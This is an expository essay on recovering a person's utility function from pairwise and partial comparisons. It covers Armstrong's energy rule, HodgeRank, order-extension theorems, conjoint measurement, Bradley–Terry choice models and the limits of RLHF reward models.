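HodgeRank splits the data into the differences that the scores reproduce and a remainder that consists entirely of preferences that form cycles. Jiang and colleagues call the size of this remainder a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. The ranking explains most of the data if the remainder is small, but they think that no reasonable ranking of the items exists if it is large.

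In the example with the flats, the squares of the five stated differences add up to 5. The utilities leave a remainder of 1/3, so they account for about 93% of the total. In the cycle of desserts, they account for none of it. The diner with circular preferences gets three equal utilities, and so does one who doesn't mind which dessert arrives, but the remainder is 3 for the first diner and 0 for the second. Armstrong uses the energy only to choose the utilities, but a synthesis could also report this remaining energy as a warning that some of its equalities are really conflicts.

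The person choosing a flat was consistent in the ordinary sense, though, since they preferred A to B, B to C, and A to C. The remainder of 1/3 arises because the differences between A and B and between B and C add up to 2, but they gave the difference between A and C as 1. Jiang and colleagues point out that if one records every preference as a difference of exactly 1, the total around a triangle of items is 1 when the preferences are transitive and 3 when they are circular, but never 0. So when people say only which of two things they prefer, part of the remainder comes from treating all their preferences as equally strong.

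Jiang and colleagues also show that when every pair has been compared and all the comparisons are equally important, each item's best score is its average margin over the others. This is a version of the Borda count, an old voting method, and it gives the same ranking as Armstrong's first method. So addition works well if no comparisons are missing. It went wrong with the flats because the person had compared only half of the ten pairs, and B appeared in four of those five comparisons.

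Least-squares scores are also quick to compute, since finding them only requires solving a set of linear equations. A more obvious way to handle conflicts is Kemeny optimisation, which looks for the order that contradicts as few comparisons as possible, but no one knows a fast way to do this for long lists.

The remainder has a local part, made of triangles, and a global part, made of longer loops. Jiang and colleagues imagine many gourmets who disagree on how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or caviar, foie gras and truffles, but almost all of whom prefer anything in the second group to anything in the first. The inconsistencies would then be local, and the ranking would be reliable for foods far apart in it but unreliable for foods close together.

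Unfortunately, Armstrong's comparisons may tend to produce the other kind. They change one thing at a time, so two features with two settings each give four worlds connected in a square, with no triangles. Suppose our runner prefers running to walking by 1 if Sweden's economy grows and by 3 if it shrinks, and prefers growth to shrinkage by 1 either way. We can go from running while the economy grows to walking while it shrinks by two routes. If the runner starts walking first, the total loss is 1 + 1 = 2. If the economy shrinks first, it is 1 + 3 = 4. No single comparison looks odd, so we can find the conflict only by going all the way round the square.

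Jiang and colleagues also note that circular preferences needn't be mistakes. Even one person who judges by several criteria can have them. The method measures the circular part and sets it aside. Building a utility function from the rest and acting on it is a further decision.

### Outcomes that no comparison links

So far, a chain of comparisons has connected all the outcomes in each example. Armstrong calls two outcomes *linked* if such a chain connects them, whichever direction the comparisons point. He divides the outcomes into classes, where each outcome is linked to every other outcome in its class and to none outside it. Once the utility of any one outcome in a class is fixed, the energy rule determines the utilities of the rest. But adding 100 to every utility in a class doesn't change the energy, so the rule doesn't determine how one class compares with another.

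Suppose the person choosing a flat had said only that A was better than C and that B was better than D. There would be three classes: A and C, B and D, and E alone. Armstrong gives every class the same average utility, so A and B both get 1/2, C and D both get −1/2, and E gets 0. A then ties with B, and E ranks below A and B but above C and D, although the person never made any of these comparisons.

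A reader asked why the averages should be equal. Armstrong answered that there was no information to distinguish the classes, and that he liked the effect of adding a utility function that does distinguish them. The added function then determines how the classes compare on average, because the first function gives them equal averages.

Giving unlinked classes of outcomes the same average utility is often harmless. If the only preference is for running over walking, each state of the Swedish economy forms its own class, and equal averages make the economy irrelevant to utility. Adding a preference for Sweden's growth links the classes and corrects this.

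A problem arises when there is no such preference, as with the sorting robot. Bleggs enter the room on a conveyor belt with four positions, and the belt carries any blegg the robot doesn't pick up out of the room, where it is lost. In the robot's preferences, each step along the belt, including the last one out of the room, makes things worse by 1. But the robot has no preference between a blegg on the belt and a blegg anywhere else. So there are two classes, and Armstrong sets the average of each to 0. The four positions on the belt get 2, 1, 0 and −1, and a lost blegg gets −2.

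A blegg at the start of the belt is therefore better than one lying on the floor, which gets 0. Armstrong remarks that, by common sense, the values should start at 0 and end at −4. Equal averages also make losing a blegg only half as bad, relative to leaving it on the floor. The effect would be more serious on a longer belt. With twenty positions, a blegg at the start would get 10, more than the 8.60 for putting it in the right bin.

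Armstrong replies that the odd values seldom matter. While the robot is working, it can lift bleggs off the belt, so usually only the penalty for losing one makes a difference. The positive values matter only if bleggs are still on the belt when the task ends. He also gives the robot a preference that only its preferences involving bins should count, which removes the belt from the utility function. That works for this robot because he chose to give it such a preference.

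The robot has no such difficulty with rubes, since it prefers a rube on the floor to a rube on the belt. This extra preference links the two classes, and losing a rube lowers utility by 4.44.

Human examples can go much further wrong. Suppose someone's only preference is that n + 1 people are better than n. An idyllic village might have room for 1,000 people and the Earth for a trillion. If each extra person adds 1, and the village outcomes and the Earth outcomes each average 0, a full village gets 500. An Earth with eight billion people gets about −492 billion, because it is far below the middle of its range. The village therefore ranks far above the Earth, even though this person's only preference is for more people. A real person would have other preferences that connect villages with planets, and Armstrong would say that the synthesis should find them.

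The same convention causes a problem in Armstrong's July proposal, where a partial preference is a preorder. He spaced the worlds in each chain 2 apart and centred the chain on 0. A reader considered two chains. In the first, D is better than C, C than B, and B than A. In the second, Z is better than Y, and Y than X. A, B, C and D get −3, −1, 1 and 3, while X, Y and Z get −2, 0 and 2, so D ranks above Z.

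Suppose we add two worlds to the second chain that differ from X only in the position of one atom, and the person thinks each is very slightly worse than the one before. The chain then has five worlds, with utilities of −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. Z has risen from 2 to 4, so it ranks above D. Adding two near-copies of the worst world in one chain has changed how the best worlds in the two chains compare.

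Armstrong replied that all the comparisons within a partial preference should have the same weight. A very weak preference about an atom is a separate partial preference, and its low weight keeps it from changing the order of Z and D. The reader asked whether this merely postponed the work until one combines the preferences. Armstrong agreed that it did, and added that, without further preferences to go by, the only reasonable way to combine them was to weight them and add them up.

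The energy rule applies at that stage and reduces the problem without removing it. Low weights keep the copies of X close to X, but each copy still belongs to the same class as X, Y and Z and counts fully in the class average. If the strong preferences have a weight of 1, D starts at 1.5 and Z at 1. Four near-copies of X lower the class average, so the whole class has to move up to bring the average back to 0. Z then gets about 1.57 and ranks above D again.

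This may be rare with realistic preferences. If one can move an atom in X, one can usually move it in Y and Z too, which would copy the whole chain and leave the averages unchanged. The problem arises when someone describes one part of a chain in more detail than the rest. The reader concluded that the worlds need to be described in about equal detail everywhere. Whoever lists the worlds would have to ensure this, and they can't learn how from the person's comparisons. A single comparison between the two chains, such as D with Z, would remove this requirement, because it would link the chains and their averages would no longer matter.

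## When partial comparisons determine a complete ranking

Armstrong gets a complete ranking by adding weights to a person's comparisons, along with a convention about averages for outcomes that no comparison links. Without these additions, each comparison records only which of two outcomes is better. If the comparisons contain no cycle, at least one complete ranking agrees with all of them. But a great many rankings usually do, so the comparisons alone don't usually determine a single one.

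Someone might prefer having a garden to not having one, whatever else they have, and feel the same way about a piano and a dog. There are eight possible outcomes, from nothing at all to all three goods, and therefore 28 pairs. Each of the three preferences ranks four pairs, one for each combination of the other two goods, which makes twelve. Transitivity ranks seven more. For example, a garden and a dog are better than nothing, because a garden alone is better than nothing and adding the dog is better still. The other nine pairs remain unranked.

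### Whether any complete ranking fits

Szpilrajn (1930), in *Sur l'extension de l'ordre partiel*, proved that every partial order (a preorder with no ties between different outcomes) has a completion. If the number of outcomes is finite, we can build a completion from the top down. If we start with any outcome and keep moving to a better one, we never return to an earlier outcome, because there are no cycles. We must therefore eventually reach an outcome that nothing beats. We rank it first, remove it, and repeat the process with the rest. Each outcome is ranked only after everything better than it, so the ranking keeps every comparison.

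In the example, having all three goods must come first. No remaining outcome is preferred to any of the three pairs of goods, so any pair can come second.

Judgements that two things are equally good can also rule out a complete ranking, even when the strict preferences contain no cycle. Bossert and Suzumura (2009), in *Consistency, Choice and Rationality*, mention Luce's well-known example of sugar in coffee. Imagine a row of cups, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste a single grain, so each cup is as good as its neighbour. But someone who takes coffee without sugar will prefer the unsweetened cup at one end to the syrup at the other. No complete ranking can respect all these judgements, because transitivity would make the first and last cups equally good.

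Suzumura (1976), in *Remarks on the theory of collective choice*, showed that a set of comparisons can be extended to a complete ranking if and only if no cycle of "at least as good as" comparisons contains a strict preference.

Such a cycle rules out a completion. If x is strictly better than y, and a chain of "at least as good as" leads from y back to x, then any transitive ranking that respects the chain makes y at least as good as x, which contradicts the strict preference. If no cycle contains a strict preference, we can put two outcomes in the same group whenever a cycle passes through both. No strict preference can hold inside a group, so we can treat its members as tied. No cycle passes through more than one group, because outcomes on the same cycle belong to the same group. We can therefore rank the groups from the top down, as before.

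Bossert and Suzumura point out that anyone who violates the condition is open to a money pump, a series of trades that leaves them with what they started with and less money. They retell Howard Raiffa's story of Mr Jones, who is choosing between three properties. He might compare them on cost, space and location, and prefer whichever does better on more of the three. Suppose he ranks them, from best to worst, A, B, C for cost; B, C, A for space; and C, A, B for location. Then he prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each time by two features to one. An estate agent can charge him a small premium for each swap from A to C, from C to B, and from B back to A. His ranking on each feature is consistent, and the cycle comes entirely from how he combines them. Scoring each feature and adding the scores would avoid it.

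With infinitely many outcomes, crossing them off one at a time may never finish. Szpilrajn's theorem still holds, but the usual proof relies on Zorn's lemma, which is equivalent to the axiom of choice. The lemma guarantees that some partial order extending the original cannot be extended further. That order must be complete, because otherwise it could be extended by ranking another pair. Zeller and Stevens (2025) formally prove the version for preorders in *Order Extension and Szpilrajn's Theorem*. A proof of this kind doesn't show how to find the completion, though.

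### Whether only one fits

Dushnik and Miller (1941), in *Partially Ordered Sets*, showed that a partial order equals the intersection of all the complete rankings that extend it. These rankings therefore all agree about a pair only if the person ranked that pair or its order follows by transitivity from pairs they did rank.

If transitivity leaves a and b unranked, some completion puts a above b and another puts b above a. Adding the comparison "a is better than b" could create a cycle only if a chain of comparisons already led from b down to a, but then transitivity would have ranked b above a. So the enlarged set has no cycle, and some completion of it puts a above b. The same argument works for b above a. *Single-crossing dominance* (2019) derives the corresponding result for preorders from Suzumura's theorem.

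Comparisons therefore determine the whole ranking only if every pair is either compared directly or ranked by transitivity. If the final ranking has no ties, the person must have compared each outcome directly with the one just below it, because transitivity can rank two outcomes only through a third that lies between them. Seven comparisons can be enough to rank eight outcomes, but only if they are the seven between adjacent outcomes. In the example with the garden, the piano and the dog, the person has made twelve comparisons, and they still don't determine the ranking.

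Forty-eight strict rankings remain possible. Having none of the goods ranks last and having all three ranks first, so only the order of the other six outcomes can vary. The single goods can come in six orders. Suppose the garden is the best of them, then the piano, then the dog. If the piano and dog together rank below the garden alone, they come just below it, and the other two pairs rank above the garden in either order, which gives two rankings. Otherwise all three pairs rank above all three single goods, in any of six orders. Each of the six orders of the single goods therefore allows eight rankings.

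The number grows quickly. *Number of total orders extending inclusion on P({1,...,n})*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), gives the counts for up to six goods. The last column of the table below follows because each answer to a yes-or-no question can at best halve the number of rankings still possible.

| Goods | Outcomes | Strict completions | Further questions needed, at least |
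|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 48 | 6 |
| 4 | 16 | 1,680,384 | 21 |
| 5 | 32 | about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ | 64 |

The person hasn't told us how they would trade one good for another. Of the nine unranked pairs, three are between one good and another, such as the garden and the piano. Three more are the same choices with the third good added to both sides, and the last three are between one good and the other two together. Twelve of the 28 pairs differ in a single good, and the person has already ranked all of them, so further comparisons that change one good at a time could not help.

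This matters for Armstrong's partial preferences, which also change one thing at a time. His September definition allows a map that replaces a garden with a piano, but a person can only have that preference if they have already weighed gardens against pianos, which is the judgement we were missing.

Dushnik and Miller also defined the dimension of a partial order as the smallest number of completions needed to recover it. Three are enough here if the garden takes priority over everything else in one, the piano in another, and the dog in the third. Two are too few because each good must rank above the other two together in at least one completion, or all the completions would agree on a pair that the person left open. No completion can rank two goods this way. If the garden ranked above the piano and dog together, and the piano above the garden and dog together, then the garden and piano would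 each rank above the other. The same twelve comparisons therefore fit both someone who would give up everything else for a garden and someone who would do so for a dog.

### When the values of the goods add up

Many of the 48 rankings involve goods that affect each other. Someone might prefer a piano to a garden, but prefer a garden and a dog to a piano and a dog, because the dog needs somewhere to run. We can rule this out by assuming *independence*, which means that a preference between two outcomes doesn't change when we add the same good to both or remove it from both.

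Independence reduces the 48 rankings to 12. Suppose again that the single goods rank garden, piano, dog. The garden beats the piano, so adding the dog to both sides means that the garden and dog together beat the piano and dog. Similarly, the garden and piano beat the garden and dog, because the piano beats the dog. The only undecided comparison is the garden against the piano and dog together, and either could rank higher. Each of the six orders of the single goods therefore allows two rankings, which gives 12 in total.

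If each good has a fixed value and the value of an outcome is their sum, independence follows, because a shared good adds the same amount to both sides. With three goods, the converse also holds. Values of 4, 2 and 1 for the garden, piano and dog put the garden above the other two together, and values of 4, 3 and 2 put it below. Given independence, four questions are enough to determine the complete ranking. At most three are needed to rank the single goods, and the last is whether the person prefers the best one to the other two together. No method can always determine the ranking with three questions, because there are twelve possible rankings and three yes-or-no answers distinguish only eight.

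The general theory of such cases is *additive conjoint measurement*, which Gérard Debreu developed in 1960 and Duncan Luce and John Tukey developed in a different form in 1964. It starts from a complete ranking of combinations of features that come in many levels, such as salary and free time, and studies when one can give each level of each feature a number so that the sums reproduce the ranking. Debreu let the features vary continuously and found that, when at least three features matter, independence is enough if it holds for groups of features as well as for single ones.

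With only two features, Luce and Tukey require a further condition called double cancellation. Suppose a person likes a job with salary a and free time y, written (a, y), at least as much as (b, x), and likes (b, z) at least as much as (c, y). Double cancellation then requires that they like (a, z) at least as much as (c, x). This must hold if a job's value is the sum of its features' values, because adding a + y ≥ b + x to b + z ≥ c + y and cancelling b and y leaves a + z ≥ c + x. Luce and Tukey also assume that the levels of each feature are fine enough for a change in one feature to offset a change in the other, and that no difference is infinitely larger than another.

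Goods that one either has or lacks don't come in fine levels, and with five of them independence no longer guarantees that values add. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg found a counterexample in 1959. Call the goods a to e, and suppose someone judges that

- a and c together are better than d,
- a and d are better than b and c,
- c and d are better than a and e,
- b and e are better than a, c and d.

A complete ranking can contain all four judgements and satisfy independence, but adding up values for the individual goods cannot reproduce it. Each good appears as often on the better side of the list as on the worse side, so the two sides have the same total. To reproduce the judgements, the better side's total would have to be larger.

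One can test independence by asking whether the person prefers the garden to the piano, then asking again on the supposition that they have a dog. Armstrong's energy rule effectively assumes independence here, because each partial preference has a single weight whatever the background. Given only the three preferences in the example, the rule makes the utility of an outcome the sum of the weights of its goods, so it can return only one of the 12 additive rankings or a ranking with ties. To rank the outcomes correctly for the dog's owner, the synthesis would need another partial preference about having a garden when there is a dog to use it.

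### How many questions it takes

If a person's answers are reliable and transitive, about n log₂ n questions are enough to rank n outcomes. The person adds outcomes to the ranking one at a time, comparing each new outcome with the middle one in the ranking so far, then with the middle of the upper or lower half, and so on until its place is clear. The person deciding whether to run home needs at most eight questions to place each of the 200 worlds, so fewer than 1,600 questions determine the preferences over all 19,900 pairs.

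Knowing a person's preferences with everything else held fixed greatly reduces the number of questions needed to find their complete ranking. Eight outcomes have 40,320 possible strict rankings, and no method can always find the right one with fewer than 16 questions. If we already know that the person prefers more goods to fewer, the minimum drops to six, and if we also know that the goods' values add, it drops to four.

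Without some such structure, sorting quickly becomes impractical, because each new two-setting feature doubles the number of outcomes. Twenty such features give over a million outcomes, which would take about 20 million questions to sort. An additive ranking of the same outcomes depends on only twenty numbers.

Sorting also hides cycles. Take the diner with circular preferences about desserts. If we ask about mousse and cherry pie, and about cherry pie and maple pie, we get a ranking with maple pie at the top. We never ask about maple pie and mousse, because we assume transitivity and infer the answer. A method that asks as few questions as possible leaves no redundant answers to check for contradictions. So Armstrong, who expects contradictions and wants to learn from them, would have to ask more questions than sorting requires.

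It can be hard to work out what a set of stated preferences implies. In a CP-net, a *dominance query* is the question of whether the stated preferences imply that one outcome is better than another. To show that they do, one starts with the worse outcome and improves one variable at a time, following the stated preferences, until reaching the better one. Boutilier and colleagues found a quick method for the case where every variable has two values and at most one parent. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Finding some complete ranking that respects the network is much easier, as long as no variable depends on itself through a chain of parents.

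### When outcomes vary continuously

Some theorems appear to supply the missing comparisons for nothing. Schmeidler (1971), in *A Condition for the Completeness of Partial Preference Relations*, proved one in a note barely over a page long. As Giarlotta and Watson (2020), in *A bi-preference interplay between transitivity and completeness*, state the theorem, a preorder is complete if it meets these conditions:

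- The person strictly prefers at least one outcome to another.
- The set of outcomes is connected, meaning that it doesn't divide into two separate open parts. The amounts of money between £0 and £100 are connected, whereas a list of eight outcomes isn't.
- If a series of outcomes approaches a limit and each is at least as good as y, then the limit is also at least as good as y. The same holds with "at most as good as".
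- If x is strictly better than y, then everything close enough to x is also strictly better than y, and x is strictly better than everything close enough to y.

The last two conditions together make the preference continuous. Both steps of the proof use the fact that, in a connected space, a set that is both open and closed is either empty or the whole space.

If x is strictly preferred to y, the set of outcomes that are strictly better than y or strictly worse than x is open, by the last condition. Replacing "strictly better" with "at least as good" and "strictly worse" with "at most as good" gives a closed set. This is the same set, because anything exactly as good as y is strictly worse than x, and anything exactly as good as x is strictly better than y. Since the set is both open and closed and isn't empty, it contains every outcome, so every outcome is strictly better than y or strictly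 worse than x.

Suppose that v and w are unranked. By the previous step, v is better than y or worse than x. Suppose v is better than y; the other case works the same way with the directions reversed. The same step applied to v and y shows that w is better than y or worse than v. Since v and w are unranked, w can't be worse than v, so y is worse than both. Now consider the set of all outcomes strictly worse than both v and w. Again, allowing "at most as good" doesn't change the set, because any outcome equal to v and at most as good as w would rank v against w. The set is therefore both open and closed. It contains y but not v, which is impossible in a connected space, so no pair is unranked.

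The result depends mainly on the continuity conditions, which are stronger than they look. When pupils are ranked by both maths and French, with marks that vary continuously from 0 to 100, many pairs are unranked, so the ranking must break one of the conditions. It breaks the last one, which requires a strict preference to survive tiny changes. A pupil with 60 in maths and 50 in French ranks strictly above a pupil with 50 in both, but if the first pupil's French mark drops by a hundredth of a mark, the two are no longer ranked.

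Most choices between ways of life involve jumps as well as continuous changes. If someone is choosing between law and music at various salaries, the outcomes form two separate lines, one for each career, and the theorem doesn't apply. *Connected Incomplete Preferences* (2020) reports a converse by Khan and Uyanık: whenever the space of outcomes is not connected, some preference satisfies the theorem's other conditions and is still incomplete.

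But continuity would still rule out the most natural kind of gap. Suppose that more money is always better within each career, and take a particular job in music. The set of law salaries that the person can rank against this job is both closed and open. It is open because if a law salary is strictly better or worse than the music job, so are the salaries near it. If a law salary is equally good, the person can rank every other law salary against the job by comparing it with that one. So they can rank either all law salaries against the job or none, and the same holds with the careers swapped. They can therefore rank every offer in law against every offer in music, or no offer in one career against any in the other. Many people would be somewhere in between, sure that a very high salary in law beats a very low one in music but unable to rank the two jobs when the salaries are close.

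Economists disagree about whether topological assumptions have empirical content. Khan and Uyanık (2018), in *Topological Connectedness and Behavioral Assumptions on Preferences*, quote Peter Wakker's view that these assumptions are merely technical and "void of empirical meaning", since no observation could verify or refute them. Schmeidler thought that they might nevertheless imply "a very restrictive condition of plausible nature", and Khan and Uyanık agree with him. Schmeidler's theorem seems to count against Wakker, because it relies on continuity to derive a substantial claim about a person, that they can rank everything. If no finite set of answers can test continuity, then assuming it is a poor way to establish that claim.

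The same problem arises when one can blend any two options in any proportion, as with lotteries. Galaabaatar, Khan and Uyanık (2019), in *Completeness and transitivity of preferences on mixture sets*, obtain similar results for this setting using continuity conditions suited to blending. Weakening continuity does help. As *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory* (2021) explains, Schmeidler himself described a consumer with incomplete preferences in 1969 by requiring only that strict preferences still hold after small changes.

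### Learning a ranking from finitely many answers

Nobody can ask infinitely many questions, so with a continuum of outcomes we can at best approximate a person's ranking more and more closely. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2019), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, worked out when this is possible. An experimenter, Alice, offers Bob a series of pairs of alternatives, and he must choose one from each. After every answer, she picks any preference that fits all his choices so far. They prove that, under three main assumptions, her guesses converge to a single preference, whichever fitting preference she picks each time.

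- The questions eventually cover the space. The alternatives Alice uses come arbitrarily close to every alternative, and she eventually asks about every pair of them.
- Bob's preference is locally strict. Whenever x is at least as good as y, there are alternatives as close as you like to x and y of which the first is strictly better.
- Alice considers only a closed class of locally strict preferences, meaning that a series of preferences in the class can't converge to one outside it.

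Local strictness is assumed because Bob may choose x over y without strictly preferring x. Someone who is indifferent between all alternatives could make any choices, so total indifference fits any data. Local strictness rules out total indifference, along with any other large region of ties.

Learning can fail if the class is not closed. Suppose the alternatives are the numbers from 0 to 1, Bob prefers larger numbers, and Alice never asks about 0 itself. She might guess that Bob likes 0 as much as 1, and that his liking falls steeply to a minimum just above 0 and then rises steadily. If the minimum is below every number she has asked about, this guess fits all his answers. As she asks about smaller numbers, she can move the minimum closer to 0, so she never finds out that 0 is the number Bob likes least. Chambers and colleagues show that this can happen with any preference and any series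 of experiments if all locally strict preferences are allowed. Alice therefore has to limit in advance which preferences Bob might have. In one of their examples, about consumption at different dates, she assumes that an extra unit is always worth at least one fixed amount and at most another.

Bob may also make mistakes. If he has a strict preference between two alternatives, Chambers and colleagues assume only that he is more likely to choose the one he prefers. Alice draws the alternatives at random and picks the preference that contradicts the fewest of his choices, much as in Kemeny optimisation. Her estimate still converges, provided that she almost never draws a pair between which Bob is indifferent. If the class of preferences is simple enough, they can also bound the number of questions. It grows in proportion to

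(1/r²) × ln(1/δ),

where δ is the chance of failure that Alice will accept. To find r, compare how often Bob's choices agree with his own preference and how often they agree with one that differs from it by more than Alice can tolerate; r is the smallest such difference. Halving r quadruples the bound. *Expected utility*, in which Bob ranks lotteries by the average utility of their prizes, is simple enough for the bound to apply. *Recovering utility* (2023) takes up the related problem of recovering a utility function instead of a ranking.

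These results require Bob's preference to be complete, though not transitive. He has to pick one alternative from each pair and can't answer that he has no preference. Giarlotta and Watson observe that many psychological experiments obtain completeness by forcing a choice in this way. In their example, a perfectly rational employer might have no preference between two job candidates with very different qualifications. If Bob were that employer and Alice used the method that allows for mistakes, she would still get a complete ranking of the candidates, because her class contains only complete rankings.

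## What comparisons reveal about the strength of preferences

Even a complete ranking doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose a diner prefers maple pie to cherry pie and cherry pie to chocolate mousse, and always reports these preferences correctly. Utilities of 3, 2 and 1 fit the answers, but so do 100, 2 and 1, or 3, 2.9 and 1. If one utility function fits a set of error-free comparisons, so does any *increasing transformation* of it, meaning any change to the numbers that keeps their order. *Zero utils why utility wants to be additive*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of someone who prefers green tea to black and picks the same drink whether the teas get utilities of 5 and 1 or 3.89 and −300.

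The numbers start to matter when results are uncertain. Suppose a friend must choose for the diner between cherry pie and a surprise that is equally likely to be maple pie or mousse. If the diner's utilities are 3 for maple pie, 2 for cherry pie and 1 for mousse, the surprise is worth 2 on average, the same as cherry pie. If the utility of maple pie is raised to 100, the friend should order the surprise. If instead the utility of cherry pie is raised to 2.9, the friend should order cherry pie. Differences in utility also matter when preferences conflict, which is why Armstrong attaches weights to preferences.

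Additive conjoint measurement doesn't get strength of preference from a ranking alone, because the differences between its values are fixed only by our decision that the values should add. It turns a ranking of jobs into numbers for salary and free time, and adding each job's two numbers reproduces the ranking. Multiplying the exponentials of those numbers reproduces the same ranking, but the exponentials are spaced differently.

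### Lotteries

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s how to measure differences in utility using choices between lotteries. Suppose the mousse has a utility of 0 and maple pie has a utility of 1. The diner is offered either cherry pie for certain or a lottery between the other two desserts, and the odds are varied until the diner doesn't mind which they get. If that happens when the chance of maple pie is 60%, cherry pie has a utility of 0.6, so the step from mousse to cherry pie is worth one and a half times the step from cherry pie to maple pie. Each answer halves the range of possible odds, so seven questions are enough to find this chance to within one percentage point.

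Their theorem requires preferences over lotteries to be complete, transitive, continuous and independent. Independence here means that anyone who prefers A to B also prefers a lottery between A and C to the same lottery with B in place of A. (This is different from the independence of goods in the previous section.) Anyone whose preferences meet these conditions ranks lotteries by their average utility, and the utilities are unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, as with temperature scales.

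Armstrong's judgement about the firefighters is of this kind. He considers a 10% chance of ten deaths about as bad as one certain death, which implies that ten deaths are about ten times as bad as one.

Many people violate independence, as the economist Maurice Allais pointed out. They prefer £1 million for certain to a lottery with an 89% chance of £1 million, a 10% chance of £5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But they prefer a 10% chance of £5 million to an 11% chance of £1 million. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference requires 11% of the utility of £1 million to exceed 10% of the utility of £5 million, and the second requires the reverse.

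Even when someone obeys the axioms, their utilities may not measure strength of preference. Suppose they would be equally happy with £400 or a 50% chance of £1,000. The first £400 may matter to them as much as the next £600, or they may just dislike gambling. The explanation doesn't matter when an AI gambles on their behalf, but it could when the AI weighs their wish for money against their other wishes.

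### Inconsistent answers

People sometimes give different answers to the same question, and they probably do so more often when the options are close. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, makes this precise. The probability that someone chooses A over B is

1 / (1 + e^−(U(A) − U(B))).

In a logistic model of choice, if a diner chooses maple pie over cherry pie 73% of the time, their utilities for the two pies differ by about 1. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Some patterns of choices don't fit the model. If the diner also chooses cherry pie over mousse 88% of the time, they should choose maple pie over mousse 95% of the time. If they do so only 80% of the time, no utilities fit all three percentages.

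The unit of utility here depends on how often the person makes mistakes. Two diners might care equally about dessert, but if one barely reads the menu, that diner's estimated utilities will be closer together. The relative sizes of the differences also depend on the assumed distribution of errors. Suppose someone chooses A over B 73% of the time and C over D 99.9% of the time. The second difference is about seven times the first under Bradley–Terry, but about five times under an older model by Louis Thurstone, in which errors follow a normal distribution.

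Whitfill and Slocum (2025) make a more basic objection in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. Nearly everyone will prefer a text without an obvious spelling mistake to the same text with one, and accurate medical advice to dangerous advice. The percentages are about the same, so Bradley–Terry treats the two improvements as about equally large. But the percentages show how easily people can tell which option is better, which may not match how much better they think it is.

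### Stated strengths

A third method is to ask people how strong their preferences are. Holmes (2019), in *Categorial preferences and utility functions*, imagines someone who slightly prefers cats to dogs and strongly prefers dogs to snakes. If those strengths are 1 and 3, cats must be 4 above snakes. If the person says that cats beat snakes by only 2, no utility function fits. Holmes shows that one fits exactly when the strengths around every cycle add up to zero, counting a step in the other direction as negative. (Armstrong replied that his energy-minimising rule doesn't need this, because it looks for the closest fit.)

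If the strengths are consistent, they determine the difference between any two linked outcomes. As with the energy rule, they don't determine how far to move one class of outcomes relative to another that isn't linked to it. A reader suggested using lotteries instead, and Holmes noticed that this could leave more undetermined. For example, if six outcomes are split into two groups of three and each lottery uses outcomes from only one group, one has to choose both the scale and the position of the second group relative to the first.

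Armstrong's weights are strengths of this kind. He assumes that people generally care little about getting a weak preference right, which is doubtful when they are uncertain how the options will turn out. A patient might slightly favour one treatment over another but care a lot about choosing correctly, because one of them could be far worse.

The assumption fails for firm judgements of equality. Suppose someone is sure that saving Ann's life is exactly as good as saving Bob's. The strength of preference is 0, so the weight is 0, and the comparison drops out of the energy formula. Other comparisons can then cause Ann's life to be ranked above Bob's without penalty. One could replace the judgement with two opposite preferences of equal weight, but the person has neither. HodgeRank avoids this problem because it keeps strength and weight separate, and Holmes treats a strength of 0 as a constraint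 like any other.

### What each kind of data leaves undetermined

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows how much one could learn from unlimited data of each kind. The paper assumes that a person gives a reward to each step in a course of events and compares such courses by their total reward, with later steps discounted. The person's errors follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and the learner knows how error-prone the person is.

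| Comparisons | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Any fragments of a course of events, with errors | Rewards for impossible steps |
| Complete courses of events, with errors | Rewards for steps that can never be reached, and some of the timing of rewards |
| Lotteries over complete courses of events | The same, and the unit of reward |
| Any fragments, without errors | Rewards for impossible steps and the unit; in some environments, everything except the order of the rewards and which are zero |
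| Complete courses of events, without errors | At least as much as with lotteries |

"Timing" here means that one can move reward between steps if every complete course of events gains or loses the same total.

A person who makes mistakes can reveal more about the strength of their preferences than one who doesn't, because mistakes are more frequent when the options are closer in value. Someone who never makes mistakes picks maple pie every time, whether it is slightly better or much better. Skalse and colleagues found that most kinds of data are enough to work out the best behaviour in a fixed environment. Error-free comparisons are an exception, because knowing the order of outcomes isn't enough when actions have uncertain results.

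This advantage relies heavily on the formula for errors, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real people are unlikely to follow it exactly. The person must also compare each pair many times for the percentages to be accurate.

We also need to know what the person is comparing. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) describes two short clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car is about to crash, and in the other, it escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because the crash hasn't happened yet, but most people would presumably prefer the second. If we assume that people compare totals, we might conclude that they like scraping walls. The paper proposes that people instead judge how far each clip falls short of the best possible decisions. In a simple simulated world, this model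 predicted human volunteers' choices better than the model based on totals. If people do compare clips this way, we can infer from their choices which behaviour is best, even when they make no errors.

### Training language models on comparisons

Developers of language models now use pairwise comparisons on a large scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and chooses one. A *reward model* learns to score responses so that the Bradley–Terry formula predicts the annotators' choices. The developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. In *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course, Lambert says that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is the usual justification for using a single score, but that essentially none of its conditions hold here. Annotators' preferences change over time, depend on how the options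 are presented, and combine many qualities that the score reduces to one number.

Datasets usually contain only one judgement of each pair, so nobody can count how often annotators would choose each response. The reward model has to estimate this frequency from similar pairs. Its training data also contain no comparisons between responses to different prompts. In Armstrong's terms, the responses to each prompt form their own linked class.

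A comparison of two responses to one prompt is much like a partial preference, since it compares two language models that differ only on that prompt. Whitfill and Slocum prove that such comparisons can't always identify the best model. In their example, model A corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, and model B slightly improves two other responses, worth 0.2 each. B wins on two of the three prompts, although A is much better overall.

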